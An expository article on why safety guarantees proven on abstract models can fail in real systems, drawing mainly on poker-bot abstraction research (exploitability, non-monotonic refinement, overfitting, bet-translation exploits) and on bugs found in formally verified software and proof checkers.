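# When safety guarantees proven on abstract models fail in the real system

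## What a guarantee about a model says

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will never do something its designers have ruled out, or will never do worse than some stated limit. Programmers have proved such guarantees for compilers and operating-system kernels, game theorists prove them for strategies, and some AI researchers want to prove them for AI systems. Every such proof is about a mathematical model, and the real system differs from that model, usually because the whole system was too large or too messy to write down. So a correct proof can fail to protect anyone. Researchers have measured this failure best in computer poker, where the rules are explicit and losses can be counted in chips.

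Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player may bet any amount up to everything they have. The program handled the cards exactly as in the real game, but its strategy came from a simplified game with only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. The strategy was nearly optimal in that simplified game, where even the best possible opponent could win only 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). When Lisý and Bowling let an opponent choose among 56 bet sizes, all legal in the real game, the same strategy lost 2,403 thousandths per hand, more than three times the 750 a player loses by folding every hand. A stronger opponent might have won more, since theirs looked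 only one action ahead.

The computation was correct. The figure of 90 holds for a game with four actions, but an opponent at a real table is not limited to those four.

### The four parts

A guarantee has the form "in model $M$, under assumptions $A$, property $P$ holds." For the poker program, $M$ is the four-action game, $A$ includes a fair deal and an opponent who cannot see the program's cards, and $P$ is that no opponent wins more than 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average. A tool, usually another program, computes the result or checks the proof. Proposals for AI with formal guarantees have much the same parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier.

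A guarantee can fail in the real system at any of the four points. The poker program failed at the model. Software provides examples of the other three, and Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) surveyed such failures in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that run across several machines and whose code came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the communication protocols that the proofs covered.

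Eleven of the 16 failures occurred because the unverified code around the proven part did not behave as the proof assumed. One system, Chapar, used algorithms that assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer value. More recently, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a similar gap in a compression program proven correct in Lean, a widely used proof checker. Testing the program with large numbers of unusual inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proof assumes is correct.

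Two more of Fonseca's bugs were in the property as stated. The specification of the IronFleet system never required it to carry out each request exactly once, so proving that the code met the specification did not rule out carrying out a request twice when the network delivered it twice. The poker property has similar limits. It bounds the average loss per hand, but a player could still lose heavily in one evening, and it does not guarantee large winnings against a weak opponent.

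The last three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of them could make an incorrect program pass as verified. Proof checkers are small and heavily scrutinised, but they also fail now and then. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a point release of July 28 fixed a bug that let a malicious program get Lean's core to accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) traces the discovery to a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, that Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example. A second, independently written checker did not have the same bug, but it had a different one that an attacker could have exploited in the same proof.

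Whether a restriction counts as part of the model or as an assumption is partly a choice of description. The four-action game can be described as real poker plus an assumption that nobody ever makes any other bet. The distinction is still useful because engineers can test a written assumption, for example by deliberately duplicating packets and watching what happens, whereas a move missing from the model appears nowhere in the proof. The four-action game contains no sequence of play in which a player bets a third of the pot, so no theorem about that game applies to such a bet.

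### Strategies and the worst case

The poker guarantee depends on definitions that *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) states formally. An extensive game is a tree in which each branch is an action by a player or by chance, such as the turn of a card. A history is the sequence of actions up to some point, and every finished history gives each player a payoff. An information set is a group of histories that the player who must act cannot tell apart. In poker, these histories differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. A strategy, written $\sigma$, assigns a probability to every available action at each information set. The probabilities must be the same throughout an information set because players cannot act on cards they cannot see. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's winnings equal the other's losses.

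Write $u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ for player 1's average winnings when the two players use strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and $u_2$ for player 2's. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given, known strategy. The amount it earns for player 2 is

$$b_2(\sigma_1) = \max_{\sigma_2} u_2(\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one. For two-player zero-sum games there is a much stronger result, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928:

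$$v^* = \max_{\sigma_1} \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2} \max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

On the left, player 1 commits to a strategy first and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the order is reversed. The two sides are equal, so a player who randomises well loses nothing by making the whole strategy public, as long as the cards stay hidden. The common number $v^*$ is the value of the game for player 1.

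In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy gives a worst-case guarantee. Suppose player 1 plays the equilibrium strategy $\sigma_1$ and player 2 switches from their equilibrium strategy to another. Player 2 was already playing a best response, so the switch cannot raise player 2's winnings, and because the game is zero-sum, it cannot lower player 1's. Player 1 therefore gets at least the equilibrium value $v^*$ against every possible opponent, including one who knows $\sigma_1$, and needs no theory of how the opponent thinks. This argument fails outside zero-sum games, where a switch that doesn't benefit player 2 can still greatly harm player 1.

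Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. An equilibrium strategy for player 1 holds player 2 to $-v^*$, and the exploitability of any strategy $\sigma_1$ is the extra amount that a best response collects:

$$\varepsilon_1(\sigma_1) = b_2(\sigma_1) + v^*.$$

Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for every strategy that guarantees less than $v^*$. Rock-paper-scissors, played for one point a round, has value zero, and playing each move a third of the time has exploitability zero. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's strategy has an exploitability of 0.25 points per round.

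In large poker games, nobody knows $v^*$ for a single seat in advance. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, avoid this problem by having the players swap seats after each hand. The value of a pair of hands is then zero by symmetry, and exploitability is the best responder's average winnings over the two seats. Johanson and colleagues also point out that an adversary without the complete strategy would be unlikely to win the full amount. Exploitability is therefore a pessimistic measure, and it best suits safety claims about systems that somebody may have the time and motive to study.

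### Abstractions

Real poker was long too big to solve directly. The standard method, as Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, lays it out, is to build a smaller game that resembles the original, compute an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game, and map the resulting strategy back to the original. The smaller game is an abstraction. Waugh and colleagues define one for each player $i$ as a pair:

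$$\alpha_i = \langle \alpha_i^I, \alpha_i^A \rangle.$$

The component $\alpha_i^I$ is a coarser partition of the histories at which player $i$ acts, merging some of the player's real information sets. $\alpha_i^A$ gives the subset of legal actions that the player may still use at each history, and this subset must be the same for all histories that $\alpha_i^I$ groups together. If no information sets are merged and no actions are removed, the player has the null abstraction.

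Information abstraction merges information sets. For example, a poker program might treat all hands of roughly equal strength as one hand. Action abstraction removes actions. The four-action program used only action abstraction and could distinguish every card. To use its strategy in the real game, the program also needs an action translation rule, which maps each off-tree action (a legal move that the abstract game lacks) to an action in the abstract game.

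Both kinds of abstraction restrict the strategies players can choose from, and the effect on the guarantee depends on whose strategies they restrict. If they restrict only the program's strategies, the program may win less than it could have, but the bound it computes is still a minimum over every real opponent. If they restrict the opponent's strategies, the minimum in von Neumann's formula is taken over a smaller set. The proof is unchanged, but "every opponent" now means every opponent in the model. For example, if neither player can choose scissors in rock-paper-scissors, paper never loses, and "always paper" is an exact equilibrium strategy with exploitability zero. In the full game, an opponent can beat it every round by playing scissors. A model like this, which lacks some of the real system's behaviour, is called an under-approximation.

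The point also applies outside card games. Sandholm observes that any description of a real situation as a game is already an abstraction, and that nobody could know how the game relates to reality without results showing how the coarseness of the description affects the quality of the strategy.

### The poker games and their units

Texas hold'em uses a standard 52-card deck. In the two-player form one player puts in the small blind and the other the big blind, which is twice as large, and each receives two private cards. Four rounds of betting follow. Three public cards appear after the first round, one after the second and one after the third. In each round the players take turns to fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet and allow at most four bets a round. In no-limit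 hold'em a player may bet any whole amount from a minimum up to their entire stack.

That one difference in the betting rule makes the no-limit game far larger. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, found that limit hold'em has $3.16 \times 10^{17}$ states, which fall into $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ information sets. Older papers often round the number of states up to $10^{18}$. The no-limit game that the Annual Computer Poker Competition adopted in 2010, with a big blind of \$100 and stacks of \$20,000, has $6.31 \times 10^{164}$ states and $6.38 \times 10^{161}$ information sets. Johanson estimates that the standard algorithm would need about $10^{138}$ yottabytes of memory to solve it (a yottabyte is $10^{24}$ bytes).

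Leduc hold'em is a small poker game designed so that researchers can compute everything exactly. Its deck has six cards: two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player antes one chip and gets one private card. After a round of betting, one public card is dealt and the players bet again. A player whose card pairs the public card wins; otherwise the higher card wins. In the limit version, bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets or raises per round. In the no-limit version, each player starts with 12 chips. Limit Leduc has only 288 information sets but more than $10^{86}$ deterministic strategies, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017).

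Papers on Texas hold'em mostly report results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, which they abbreviate as mBB/h, mbb/g or mb/g. Always folding costs 750 because the folder loses the small blind (500) in one seat and the big blind (1,000) in the other. Strong professionals aim to win about 50, as Johanson and colleagues note. At the bottom of the scale, Bowling and colleagues count limit hold'em as essentially solved once exploitability is below 1. Their reasoning is statistical. A person who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, luck alone could hide an edge of

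$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.001 \text{ big blinds.}$$

Other papers use other units, and the abbreviations do not always show the difference. Waugh and colleagues report Leduc results in thousandths of a "small bet", which is two chips in their limit game and one chip in their no-limit game. Losing just the one-chip ante is therefore a loss of 500 in the limit game and 1,000 in the no-limit game. *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, 2009) uses dollars per hand, where a dollar is half a big blind in its Texas hold'em game and a whole ante in its Leduc game.

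Figures from different games are not comparable even in the same unit, because how much a player can lose by a mistake depends on the rules. In limit hold'em, a player who always calls loses 1,163 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a perfect opponent, by Johanson and colleagues' calculation. In no-limit hold'em, the opponent can wait for the last card and then bet everything whenever the odds are better than even, which wins a quarter of a stack per hand on average. With the competition's stacks of 200 big blinds, Lisý and Bowling put that at about 50,000 thousandths, some 43 times the limit figure. With stacks of 100 big blinds, which their four-action program used, it would be half that.

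## Why a more detailed model can give worse play

The four-action poker program lost heavily because its model was crude, and the obvious remedy is a better model. For years, whenever a faster computer or algorithm arrived, poker researchers built a larger abstraction, solved it, and expected the resulting strategy to be harder to beat in the real game. *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games* (Waugh, 2009) states this expectation as an explicit assumption, which several earlier papers had also stated and none had questioned. The record seemed to support it. Roughly speaking, the team that solved the largest abstract game won the annual computer poker competition every year, and programs went from competing with strong amateurs in 2003 to beating top professionals in 2008.

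A more detailed model does not always give better play. Waugh and colleagues found counterexamples in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game in which researchers can compute exploitability exactly. They used ordinary abstractions, merging hands of similar strength and removing bet sizes as the competition teams did.

### The monotonicity assumption

An abstraction $\alpha$ refines another abstraction $\beta$, written $\alpha \sqsupseteq \beta$, if every player in $\alpha$ can make all the distinctions and take all the actions that $\beta$ allows, and perhaps more. Any strategy that a player could use in $\beta$ is then also available in $\alpha$:

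$$\Sigma_i^{\alpha} \supseteq \Sigma_i^{\beta},$$

where $\Sigma_i^{\alpha}$ is the set of player $i$'s strategies in the abstract game. It is tempting to conclude that a refinement can't hurt, since nobody has to use the extra strategies. That would be right if solving a game meant picking the least exploitable strategy from the set. But solving a game means finding an equilibrium, and the extra options change what counts as a best response on both sides.

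Monotonicity is the property that refining an abstraction never raises exploitability in the full game. Waugh and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version, because an abstract game can have many equilibria and they need not be equally good in the real one. Strong monotonicity requires every equilibrium strategy of the finer game to be at most as exploitable as every equilibrium strategy of the coarser game:

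$$\varepsilon_i(\sigma_i^{\alpha}) \le \varepsilon_i(\sigma_i^{\beta}) \quad \text{for all equilibria } \sigma^{\alpha}, \sigma^{\beta}.$$

Weak monotonicity compares only the best equilibrium strategy of each game:

$$\min_{\sigma^{\alpha}} \varepsilon_i(\sigma_i^{\alpha}) \le \min_{\sigma^{\beta}} \varepsilon_i(\sigma_i^{\beta}).$$

Practitioners were relying on the strong version, because most game solvers return whichever equilibrium they happen to reach. Both versions fail, even when only one side's abstraction is refined. Player monotonicity covers refining the player's own abstraction while the opponent's stays fixed, and opponent monotonicity covers the reverse.

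### A game small enough to solve by hand

A two-row game from the same paper shows why. The row player chooses A or B, the column player simultaneously chooses a, b, c or d, and the table gives the amount the row player wins from the column player.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the row player chooses B. The row player's average winnings against each column are then

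$$a: 7, \qquad b: 2 + 8p, \qquad c: 8 - 3p, \qquad d: 6p.$$

For the column player, d is always better than a or b, since it gives away 0 or 6 where they give away 7 and 7, or 2 and 10. The row player's real worst case is therefore the smaller of the amounts for c and d:

$$w(p) = \min(8 - 3p,\; 6p).$$

As $p$ increases, the first amount falls and the second rises, so the worst case is best where the two are equal, at $p = 8/9$. The value of the full game is $16/3$, or about 5.33.

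Suppose the modeller leaves out c and d. Against a and b alone, the row player can guarantee 7 with any $p$ from $5/8$ to 1, because $2 + 8p$ is then at least 7. All of these are equilibrium strategies of the abstract game, and the model gives no basis for choosing between them. In the real game, the worst case is 3.75 at $p = 5/8$ but the full 5.33 at $p = 8/9$, the perfect strategy, which a solver could return by luck.

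Next the modeller adds c, a real option for the opponent, which makes the model more accurate. The row player does badly against c if it chooses B too often, so the best compromise between b and c satisfies $2 + 8p = 8 - 3p$, which gives $p = 6/11$. This equilibrium is unique, and its real worst case is $6 \times 6/11$, or about 3.27. That is lower than the real worst case of every equilibrium strategy in the cruder model.

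| Columns in the model | Equilibrium $p$ | Value in the model | Real worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| a, b, d | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Option c is a reason for the row player to play A more often, and d, which gives the row player a payoff of 0 against A, is the reason not to. With c in the model and d still missing, the row player plays A too often. Had the modeller added d first, the row player would have chosen B every time and been guaranteed at least 5. Adding c moved the value computed in the model from 7 to 6.36, closer to the true 5.33, even though the strategy got worse. A designer who judged the model by how well it predicted the value of the game would have counted the change as progress.

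Adding to the row player's own options can also worsen play, but for a different reason. Suppose the model contains only B for the row player and only c for the column player. The row player must play B, which happens to be quite safe, since its worst payoff in the full table is 5. Now let the row player use A as well. Against c, A yields 8 and B yields 5, so the equilibrium strategy in the model is to play A always. In the real game, the opponent answers with d and the row player gets 0. The extra option let the row player exploit the opponent's restriction to c, which exists only in the model.

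### When refinement is safe

Waugh and colleagues could prove monotonicity in one case. If the opponent has the null abstraction, refining the player's own abstraction never increases exploitability (Theorem 3).

Let $\alpha$ refine $\beta$, with player 2 unabstracted in both, and let $\sigma_1^{\alpha}$ and $\sigma_1^{\beta}$ be player 1's equilibrium strategies in the two abstract games. Then

$$
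\begin{aligned}
v^* - \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\alpha}) &= \min_{\sigma_2 \in \Sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1^{\alpha}, \sigma_2) && (1)\\
&= \max_{\sigma_1 \in \Sigma_1^{\alpha}} \min_{\sigma_2 \in \Sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) && (2)\\
&\ge \max_{\sigma_1 \in \Sigma_1^{\beta}} \min_{\sigma_2 \in \Sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) && (3)\\
&= v^* - \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\beta}). && (4)
\end{aligned}
$$

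Line 1 rearranges the definition of exploitability. Line 2 holds because, by the minimax theorem, an equilibrium strategy has the best worst case of any strategy available to player 1 in that game. Line 3 holds because $\Sigma_1^{\alpha}$ contains $\Sigma_1^{\beta}$, and a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. Line 4 applies the first two steps to $\beta$ in reverse. Cancelling $v^*$ and changing signs gives $\varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\alpha}) \le \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\beta})$.

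Line 2 fails when the opponent is also abstracted. An equilibrium strategy then has the best worst case against the opponent's abstract strategies, $\Sigma_2^{\alpha}$, while exploitability still depends on all the real ones, $\Sigma_2$. The argument about larger sets still holds, but it now applies to the guarantee inside the model rather than to exploitability. In the example with B and c, giving the row player another option raised the guarantee inside the model from 5 to 8 but lowered the real worst case from 5 to 0.

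Line 2 also gives something stronger than monotonicity. As Fujii (2023), in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*, points out, the equilibrium strategy against an unabstracted opponent is the least exploitable strategy that the player's abstraction can express at all. So a designer may simplify their own side as far as necessary and still get the best that the simplification allows, provided that the other side stays whole. (A relation called alternating simulation, from the verification of systems with adversaries, has a similar asymmetry.)

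In a symmetrical game such as poker, leaving one player unabstracted means the game keeps most of the size that abstraction was supposed to remove. Waugh and colleagues therefore thought their theorem showed when abstraction is safe but didn't offer a practical way to use it. Later algorithms did find ways to leave the opponent unabstracted.

### Leduc hold'em: cards

Waugh and colleagues varied how much each player could tell about the cards in limit Leduc hold'em. In the coarser of two abstractions, a player can tell a king from the other two ranks but not a jack from a queen. In the finer one, the player knows the rank of their own card. In both, the player learns only whether the public card pairs their own. The table gives the first player's exploitability, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, for each combination of these abstractions and the null abstraction.

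| What the player can tell | Opponent: king or not | Opponent: own rank | Opponent: everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| King or not | 272.2 | 274.1 | 69.0 |
| Own rank | 401.3 | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| Everything | 348.9 | 491.0 | 0 |

The usual way to improve a poker program was to refine both players' views together. Here that means moving from the top left cell to the centre, which raises exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9. In the right-hand column, exploitability falls from 69.0 to 55.2 to zero, as Theorem 3 requires. In the middle column, where the opponent knows only their own rank and whether they have a pair, exploitability rises with each improvement in the player's own information. It reaches 491.0 when the player sees everything the rules allow, close to the 500 lost by folding every hand.

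That last strategy was about as bad as giving up, even though the player could have used the exact equilibrium strategy of real Leduc hold'em. The model left out nothing on the player's side, but the solver had optimised against an opponent with less information than a real one has.

Refinement does not always hurt, and some crude models give very poor play. When neither player could tell the three ranks apart before the public card, exploitability was 755.8. Letting both players distinguish kings greatly reduced it, but then separating jacks from queens raised it part of the way back.

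The poor results may depend on which equilibrium the solver happened to find. Waugh and colleagues computed just one for each abstract game, and the two-row example shows how much equilibria can differ. They tested this explanation with a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints, which standard software solves exactly) that finds the equilibrium strategy of an abstract game with the lowest exploitability in the full game. Choosing this strategy helps in some cases. For a player who sees everything, facing an opponent who can only tell jacks from the rest, it reduces exploitability from 345.7 to 232.9.

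Choosing the least exploitable equilibrium does not remove the pathology. When both players know their own rank, the best equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 357.7, still far above the 272.2 of the coarser game. For a player who sees everything against the same opponent, the lowest exploitability is 482.7. Weak monotonicity therefore also fails, both when the player's own view is refined and when the opponent's is. Searching for the best equilibrium is impractical because it takes as much work as solving the game with an unabstracted opponent, and anyone who can do that may as well use Theorem 3. A player who cannot tell their own card before the public card arrives, but whose model leaves the opponent unabstracted, has an exploitability of only 219.3, which is lower than the 232.9 that the player with full information reached by luck.

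### Leduc hold'em: bets

The no-limit experiments varied the bet sizes instead. The full game allowed 12, from a quarter of the pot to all-in, and the abstract games allowed one to four of them. Waugh and colleagues chose an action translation rule under which adding a bet size is a true refinement. Exploitability is again in thousandths of a small bet, which is one chip here.

| Bets in the model | Both players restricted | Only the opponent restricted | Only the player restricted |
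|---|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 247.7 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 390.4 | 2.8 |
| Pot, double pot, all-in | 255.4 | 276.1 | 0.4 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 193.7 | 2.8 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 94.0 | 103.2 | 0.4 |

Adding a pot-sized bet to a model that had only all-in bets raised exploitability from 238.0 to 373.3. When a double-pot bet was added as well, exploitability was still above 238.0. A team that modeled two or three bet sizes instead of one could therefore have run a much larger computation and ended up with a weaker program.

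In the right-hand column, a player whose only bet is all-in gives up only 5.7 thousandths if the strategy comes from a model in which the opponent can make every bet. If the model restricts the opponent to all-in bets instead, the player gives up 247.7 thousandths. In every row, a player restricted along with the opponent does slightly better than a player with all 12 bet sizes who faces the restricted opponent, because the unrestricted player has more ways to profit from a weakness that real opponents don't have.

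### Why the competitions did not show it

Larger models could give weaker strategies, yet the teams with the largest models kept winning. To investigate why, Waugh ran a tournament among 25 Leduc strategies, one for each combination of the abstractions, and scored it in two ways that the real competition used. The first ranked the strategies by average winnings against all the others. The second eliminated the strategy with the lowest winnings and repeated this until one remained.

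Exploitability predicted the results poorly under both scorings, with a correlation of 0.15 under the first and 0.30 under the second. The exact equilibrium won the elimination contest but came fourth on average winnings. A strategy with exploitability 620 finished in the middle of the field, while one with exploitability 200 came second from last under both scorings.

Waugh's explanation is based on dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, so playing it is an error against any opponent. Solutions to larger abstract games tend to contain fewer of these errors. The programs in these contests mostly played fixed strategies and did not search for each other's weaknesses, so a program won by making fewer errors than its opponents, which seldom exploited the weaknesses a determined adversary would have found. Competition results therefore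 measured playing strength but gave only weak evidence about worst-case performance.

### Limit Texas hold'em

A pathology found in a game as small as Leduc hold'em might not occur in a large one. Nobody could check at first, because a straightforward best-response calculation for limit Texas hold'em would have taken ten years even at three billion game states per second. Johanson and colleagues cut this to 76 processor-days, or little more than a day on 72 processors. Their program goes through the public events of a hand (the bets and the face-up cards) and evaluates all the possible private hands together at each point. It also treats deals that differ only by an exchange of suits as one.

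They then measured the exploitability of more than three dozen strategies, and in this game the old assumption held up well. The University of Alberta's competition programs became steadily less exploitable over four years as their abstractions grew. Strategies from each of four methods of grouping hands also became less exploitable as the number of groups increased. In two of the comparisons, the larger model was a refinement in the strict sense, splitting each of five or six groups of hands in two. Both refinements made the strategy slightly less exploitable.

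This is good evidence that the pathology is uncommon in card abstractions of that kind and size. But it is weaker than you would expect from the number of strategies, because only those two comparisons test monotonicity as Waugh and colleagues define it. The others compare a larger model with a smaller one that it doesn't strictly contain. The evidence also doesn't apply to bet sizes, which the rules of limit hold'em fix.

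The measurements confirmed the other half of the Leduc findings, that tournament results do not reveal a program's worst case. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the 2010 competition, had an exploitability of 300 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A version of Alberta's Hyperborean had the lowest exploitability measured, 135, but lost narrowly to Rockhopper. PULPO, which won the event for total winnings, had 399. Even 135 is more than two and a half times what a strong professional hopes to win.

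### Solving the wrong game too well

Two other results in the same paper concern models that stayed the same size. The first is about how long to run the solver. The standard algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization, repeatedly simulates play of the abstract game, and after each pass shifts probability at every decision toward the actions that would have earned more. Its average strategy approaches an equilibrium of the abstract game. Johanson and colleagues ran it for several billion passes on two abstractions of equal size, and periodically measured the strategy's exploitability in real limit hold'em. It fell quickly at first, then rose slowly and steadily, while exploitability in the abstract game continued to fall.

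They call this a form of overfitting, the machine-learning term for a system that keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. The two-row game shows how this can happen. Suppose an unfinished computation on the model with columns a, b and c has reached $p = 0.7$. The strategy's worst case is 5.9 in the model and 4.2 in the real game. If the solver continues to the exact equilibrium at $p = 6/11$, the worst case in the model improves to 6.36, but the real one drops to 3.27 because the extra computation only fits the strategy to the absence of column d.

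When the proven bound tightens, a designer can't tell from the model if the real bound is loosening. Early stopping would help, but knowing when to stop requires a measurement in the full game, which the designer usually can't make.

The second result is that falsifying a game's payoffs can make the resulting strategy less exploitable. Polaris, the program that played human professionals in 2008, included some strategies from deliberately falsified games, to make it bet more aggressively against weak players. One of these, called Orange, came from a game in which a player received 7 per cent more than the true amount for every win. The researchers expected this to make Orange more exploitable. Instead its exploitability was 227.5, against 235.3 for the strategy from the same abstraction with correct payoffs. Three other strategies from falsified games were also less exploitable than those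 from the same abstractions with correct payoffs.

Johanson and colleagues followed this up in a smaller abstraction, varying the bonus for winning from minus 25 to plus 25 per cent. Exploitability was 267.2 with the true payoffs and 261.2 with a 4 per cent bonus, a reduction of only about 2 per cent. They guess that the bonus masks some of the errors that the abstraction introduces.

That guess is possible in principle. If the two-row model with a, b and c overstates the payoff for B against c as 6 instead of 5, the equilibrium moves from $p = 6/11$ to $p = 0.6$, and the real worst case improves from 3.27 to 3.6 because the new error partly cancels another. A different false payoff would have lowered the real worst case, and there is no way to tell from the model alone which errors help and which do harm.

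### Measurements since 2011

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) repeats the warning that a strictly finer abstraction may not lower exploitability. Newer experiments mostly show the favourable pattern that Johanson and colleagues found.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, tested enlarged versions of two toy games, a one-card poker game with 256 cards and Leduc hold'em with 13 ranks. They grouped cards in three ways: by strength, by a method borrowed from language processing, and at random. With the first two methods, exploitability generally fell as the number of groups grew. With random grouping, adding groups did not reduce exploitability in the 256-card game and reduced it only slightly in Leduc. Extra detail seems to help when it separates hands that a good player would treat differently.

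*Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) measured exploitability in the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, a variant with two sets of public cards, and an artificial game with random payoffs. It tested 20, 50 and 200 groups of hands under several grouping methods and two solving algorithms. Each increase in the number of groups lowered exploitability in all 36 combinations. In the hold'em endgames, for instance, grouping hands by their chance of winning gave an exploitability of 0.53 per cent of the pot with 20 groups, 0.33 with 50 and 0.19 with 200.

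*Abstraction Agent*, a second paper by Li and Huang (2026), uses a language model to propose features for grouping hands. On two endgames that start one round earlier, exploitability again fell with each increase from 20 to 50 to 100 groups, both with those features and with the conventional measure of hand strength. How hands were grouped could matter more than the number of groups. On one of the two boards, exploitability was 3.4 per cent of the pot with 20 groups based on hand strength, but 13.1 per cent with 50 random groups.

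None of this contradicts the Leduc results. In both of their papers, Li and Huang cluster from scratch at each size, so the 50-group model is generally not a refinement of the 20-group one. Each size also has at least twice as many groups as the one before, so a reversal like the one Waugh and colleagues found when they split jacks from queens could easily go unnoticed between two sizes.

Fujii designed an experiment to avoid this problem. He measured how much each kind of information matters in Goofspiel, a bidding game with numbered cards, by hiding it from one player and seeing how much that player's winnings fell. The comparison would mean little if hiding information could make a player stronger, so Fujii left the opponent unabstracted in all 16 versions of the game. The player's winnings then rose with more information, as Theorem 3 predicts.

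*Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating a grouping of hands by an upper limit on the performance it permits, which can be found without solving the game. This limit is useful for rejecting a grouping that discards too much, but it can't certify the strategy that a solver will return. For example, the best strategy available to the Leduc player with complete information had an exploitability of zero, but the solver found one with an exploitability of 491.

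All of these later experiments vary what players can tell apart but don't change the legal actions. So they don't show how often the betting results from no-limit Leduc, where one extra bet size raised exploitability by more than half, would recur in a larger game.

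## Opponent moves that the model leaves out

A no-limit poker program constantly faces bets that its abstract game lacks. In the 2007 computer poker competition, a program called GS3 finished second with a model of four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. *State Translation in No-Limit Poker* (Schnizlein, 2009) describes GS3's match against PokeMinn, a program that Schnizlein had helped to write. PokeMinn finished second from last, yet it won 42 big blinds a hand from GS3, 56 times what GS3 would have lost by folding every hand. Nobody had designed PokeMinn to exploit the bets missing from GS3's model, but it regularly bet more than 100 chips into a pot of 12 or fewer and then bet everything. GS3 treated the first bet as a pot-sized one and called, then folded to the second.

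### Hard translation

A program that plays from an abstract game keeps a second record of each hand, using only actions from the abstract game. When the opponent makes an off-tree bet, the program uses an action translation rule to pick a bet size from the abstract game, enters that size in the record, and looks up its strategy for the recorded hand. Several competition programs measured the similarity of two bets by dividing the smaller by the larger, and always picked the most similar size. Schnizlein and colleagues call any rule that always translates the same bet in the same way hard translation.

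Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, each player has 1,000 left, and the abstract game contains only a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. A bet $b$ is equally similar to both when

$$\frac{10}{b} = \frac{b}{1000}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \sqrt{10 \times 1000} = 100.$$

The program therefore reads a bet of 99 as a bet of 10. If it calls, the real pot is 208 chips, but the pot in its record is 30.

Now the opponent bets the remaining 901 chips with worthless cards. A bluff of 901 into a pot of 208 is profitable if the other player folds more than 81 per cent of the time. The program, however, records the bet as 990 into a pot of 30, which is profitable only if the other player folds more than 97 per cent of the time. Folding 97 per cent of the time can therefore be right for the recorded hand but far too often for the real one. An opponent who makes both bets against this strategy gains 109 chips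 in 97 per cent of cases and loses 1,000 in the rest, an average profit of about 76 chips. The program's strategy is still an equilibrium of the abstract game, which doesn't allow a bet of 99.

An opponent can exploit hard translation by knowing only which bets the program treats alike. If a check counts as a bet of 1, the program in the example treats every bet between about 3 and 100 chips as a bet of 10. The opponent can bet 99 with good hands and 4 with poor ones and get the same reply. Schnizlein and colleagues point out that merged cards are harder to exploit, because an opponent can't choose the cards and must also know how the program plays them. They also wrote a procedure that could estimate with high accuracy, within 100 hands, the bet size at which a program switches from one interpretation to another.

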